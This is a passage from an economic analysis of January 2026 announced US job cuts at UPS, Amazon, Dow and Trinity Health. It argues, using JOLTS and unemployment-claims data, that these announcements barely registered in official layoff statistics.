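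Layoffs fell again after June, to 38,000 in July, and were 46,000 in September, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges levels and rates by industry and region, seasonally adjusted* (2026). Estimates for an industry this small vary a lot from month to month, so the six-month average is better evidence than any single month's figure.

Health care layoffs were lower than in the 2025 months available for comparison, April (180,000) and July (165,000). This doesn't show whether Challenger, Gray & Christmas miscounted Trinity Health's cuts, because even a real cut of 13,965 jobs would equal only 9% of one month's layoffs in the industry, and Trinity could have spread it over several months.

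The chemical figures are no more informative. Layoffs in nondurable manufacturing, which includes chemicals, were relatively high in January, at 58,000, but Dow didn't announce its plan to cut 4,500 jobs until the 29th. Those cuts, some of them abroad, equal about a tenth of the group's average monthly layoffs.

US employers added an average of 86,000 jobs a month from January to October 2026, up from 9,700 a month in 2025, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026).

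### New unemployment claims

New claims for unemployment benefits were close to two-year lows for most of January 2026. Wallace reported that they rose by 22,000, to 231,000, in the week ending 31 January. UPS and Amazon announced their cuts that week, but neither announcement can explain the rise, because UPS planned no layoffs and Amazon's affected staff in Washington were not due to leave for about three months.

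The low January figures weren't clear evidence of a strong labour market either. Samuel Tombs, an economist at Pantheon Macroeconomics, told CNN that weak holiday hiring had probably left employers with fewer temporary workers to let go.

If all 108,435 announced job cuts had led to unemployment claims, spread evenly over the rest of the year, they would have added about 2,300 claims a week. That is roughly 1% of a normal week's claims and far smaller than the 22,000 rise in the last week of January.

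Jobless claims later fell further. The four-week average, which had mostly stayed between 200,000 and 240,000 since the start of 2022, was down to 194,000 by 28 November 2026 (Brown, *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low*, 2026). In the last of those four weeks, claims were 181,000, the lowest since 1969 (ABC News, *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969*, 2026). An economist cautioned that the adjustment for Thanksgiving may have distorted that week's figure (EconoTimes, *U.S. Jobless Claims Fall to 181,000, Lowest Since May 1969*, 2026).

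### Why a large announcement can leave so little trace

The largest January announcements would have reached the official figures at different times, and some would never have counted as layoffs at all.

| Employer | Announced cuts | How and when the jobs were due to go | Where they would appear in JOLTS |
|---|---:|---|---|
| UPS | Up to 30,000 | Attrition and buyouts during 2026 | Quits or retirements |
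| Amazon | About 16,000 | In Washington State, late April to late June | Layoffs, for US jobs only |
| Dow | About 4,500 | In stages until about the end of 2027 | Layoffs, for US jobs only |
| General Motors | About 1,100 | From 5 January | Layoffs in January |
| Nike | 775 | At the Memphis sites, from 3 April | Layoffs in April |

The largest effect comes from UPS, where about 5,800 drivers were due to leave in April under the buyout. The bureau would count them as quits or retirements. The transportation, warehousing and utilities sector had 156,000 quits that month, so the drivers would be hard to notice in that figure too.

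Without UPS's 30,000 cuts and the 13,965 suspected at Trinity, January's total falls to about 64,500, plus an unknown number of billing jobs that Trinity did cut. Spread over the remaining 11 months of the year, those 64,500 cuts come to about 5,900 a month, or 0.3% of ordinary monthly layoffs. The real effect was probably smaller, because Amazon's and Dow's totals include jobs abroad and other employers will have met part of their targets through attrition.

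Hiring by other companies can offset the announced cuts in payroll totals, but it doesn't lower layoff counts. A driver who leaves UPS and joins another carrier counts as one departure and one hire, so industry employment stays the same. In April, employers in transportation, warehousing and utilities hired 348,000 people and lost 296,000.

The official data therefore can't show whether employers carried out their January plans. The figures would look much the same whether Amazon dismissed all 16,000 people or cancelled the cuts. Company accounts and WARN notices are better evidence.

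### Do announcements predict layoffs?

Announcements have helped predict layoffs in the past, according to a Granger causality test that economist Menzie Chinn published on Econbrowser. Chinn noted that announcements seemed to lead layoffs more clearly without seasonal adjustment, but said using the unadjusted figures would be "kind of cheating".

Chinn doesn't report how much layoffs tend to rise after a given number of announcements, so the test can't be used to forecast layoffs from the 108,435 announced cuts. A weakening economy could also cause both the announcements and the layoffs, with the announcements coming first. JOLTS began at the end of 2000, which leaves fewer than 100 quarters to test, and the recessions in that period may strongly affect the result. Because Chinn used quarterly totals, the test is little help in predicting one month's layoffs from the previous month's announcements.

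Chinn concluded from an increase in announcements before January that layoffs should rise going into 2026. Layoffs rose slightly, from 5.22 million in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.26 million in the first quarter of 2026, then fell to 5.21 million in the second quarter and 5.11 million in the third. No wave of layoffs followed January's announcements, although one year can't refute a statistical relationship.

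### What happened to announced cuts after January

January had the highest published total of any month through November 2026. May had the second highest, with 97,006 cuts, and July had the lowest, with 33,429. CBS News' *Job cuts plunge to a 2-year low despite AI fears, economic shocks* (2026) reported that July's total was the smallest since July 2024.

January's lead over May depends on the health care figure, which has a suspected error in Trinity's job cuts. Correcting it would leave January ahead only if Trinity cut more than 2,536 billing jobs. The true number was probably lower, which would make May the month with the most announced cuts of the year.

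Announced job cuts from January through November fell 41%, from 1,170,821 in 2025 to 692,510 in 2026. Government accounted for more than half of that decline. Its cuts fell 92%, to 23,794, according to Blumenfeld. Without government, announced cuts fell about 23%.

By contrast, transportation cuts appear to have risen 172%, from 16,777 in 2025 to 45,685. January accounts for 31,243 of them, or 68%, and the industry averaged only about 1,400 a month afterwards. Without UPS's 30,000 cuts, the total would have been 7% lower than in 2025.

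Even the 172% rise may result mostly from a change in how the firm classified UPS. UPS announced 20,000 job cuts in April 2025, more than the firm recorded for all transportation companies in the first 11 months of that year. If the firm counted those cuts in full, it must have put at least some of them in another industry, most likely warehousing. Warehousing cuts fell 77% in 2026, to 21,355. Cuts in transportation and warehousing combined fell about 39%, from roughly 110,000 to 67,040.

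Announced cuts were 39% lower in January through September 2026 than in the same months of 2025, while layoffs in JOLTS, the official survey, were only 2.3% lower. Both fell by about 370,000, probably by coincidence. Most of the fall in announced cuts came from government, but JOLTS recorded about 6,000 federal layoffs in April of each year. Many of the federal workers who left in 2025 must have left in ways that the survey doesn't count as layoffs, as UPS's drivers did a year later.
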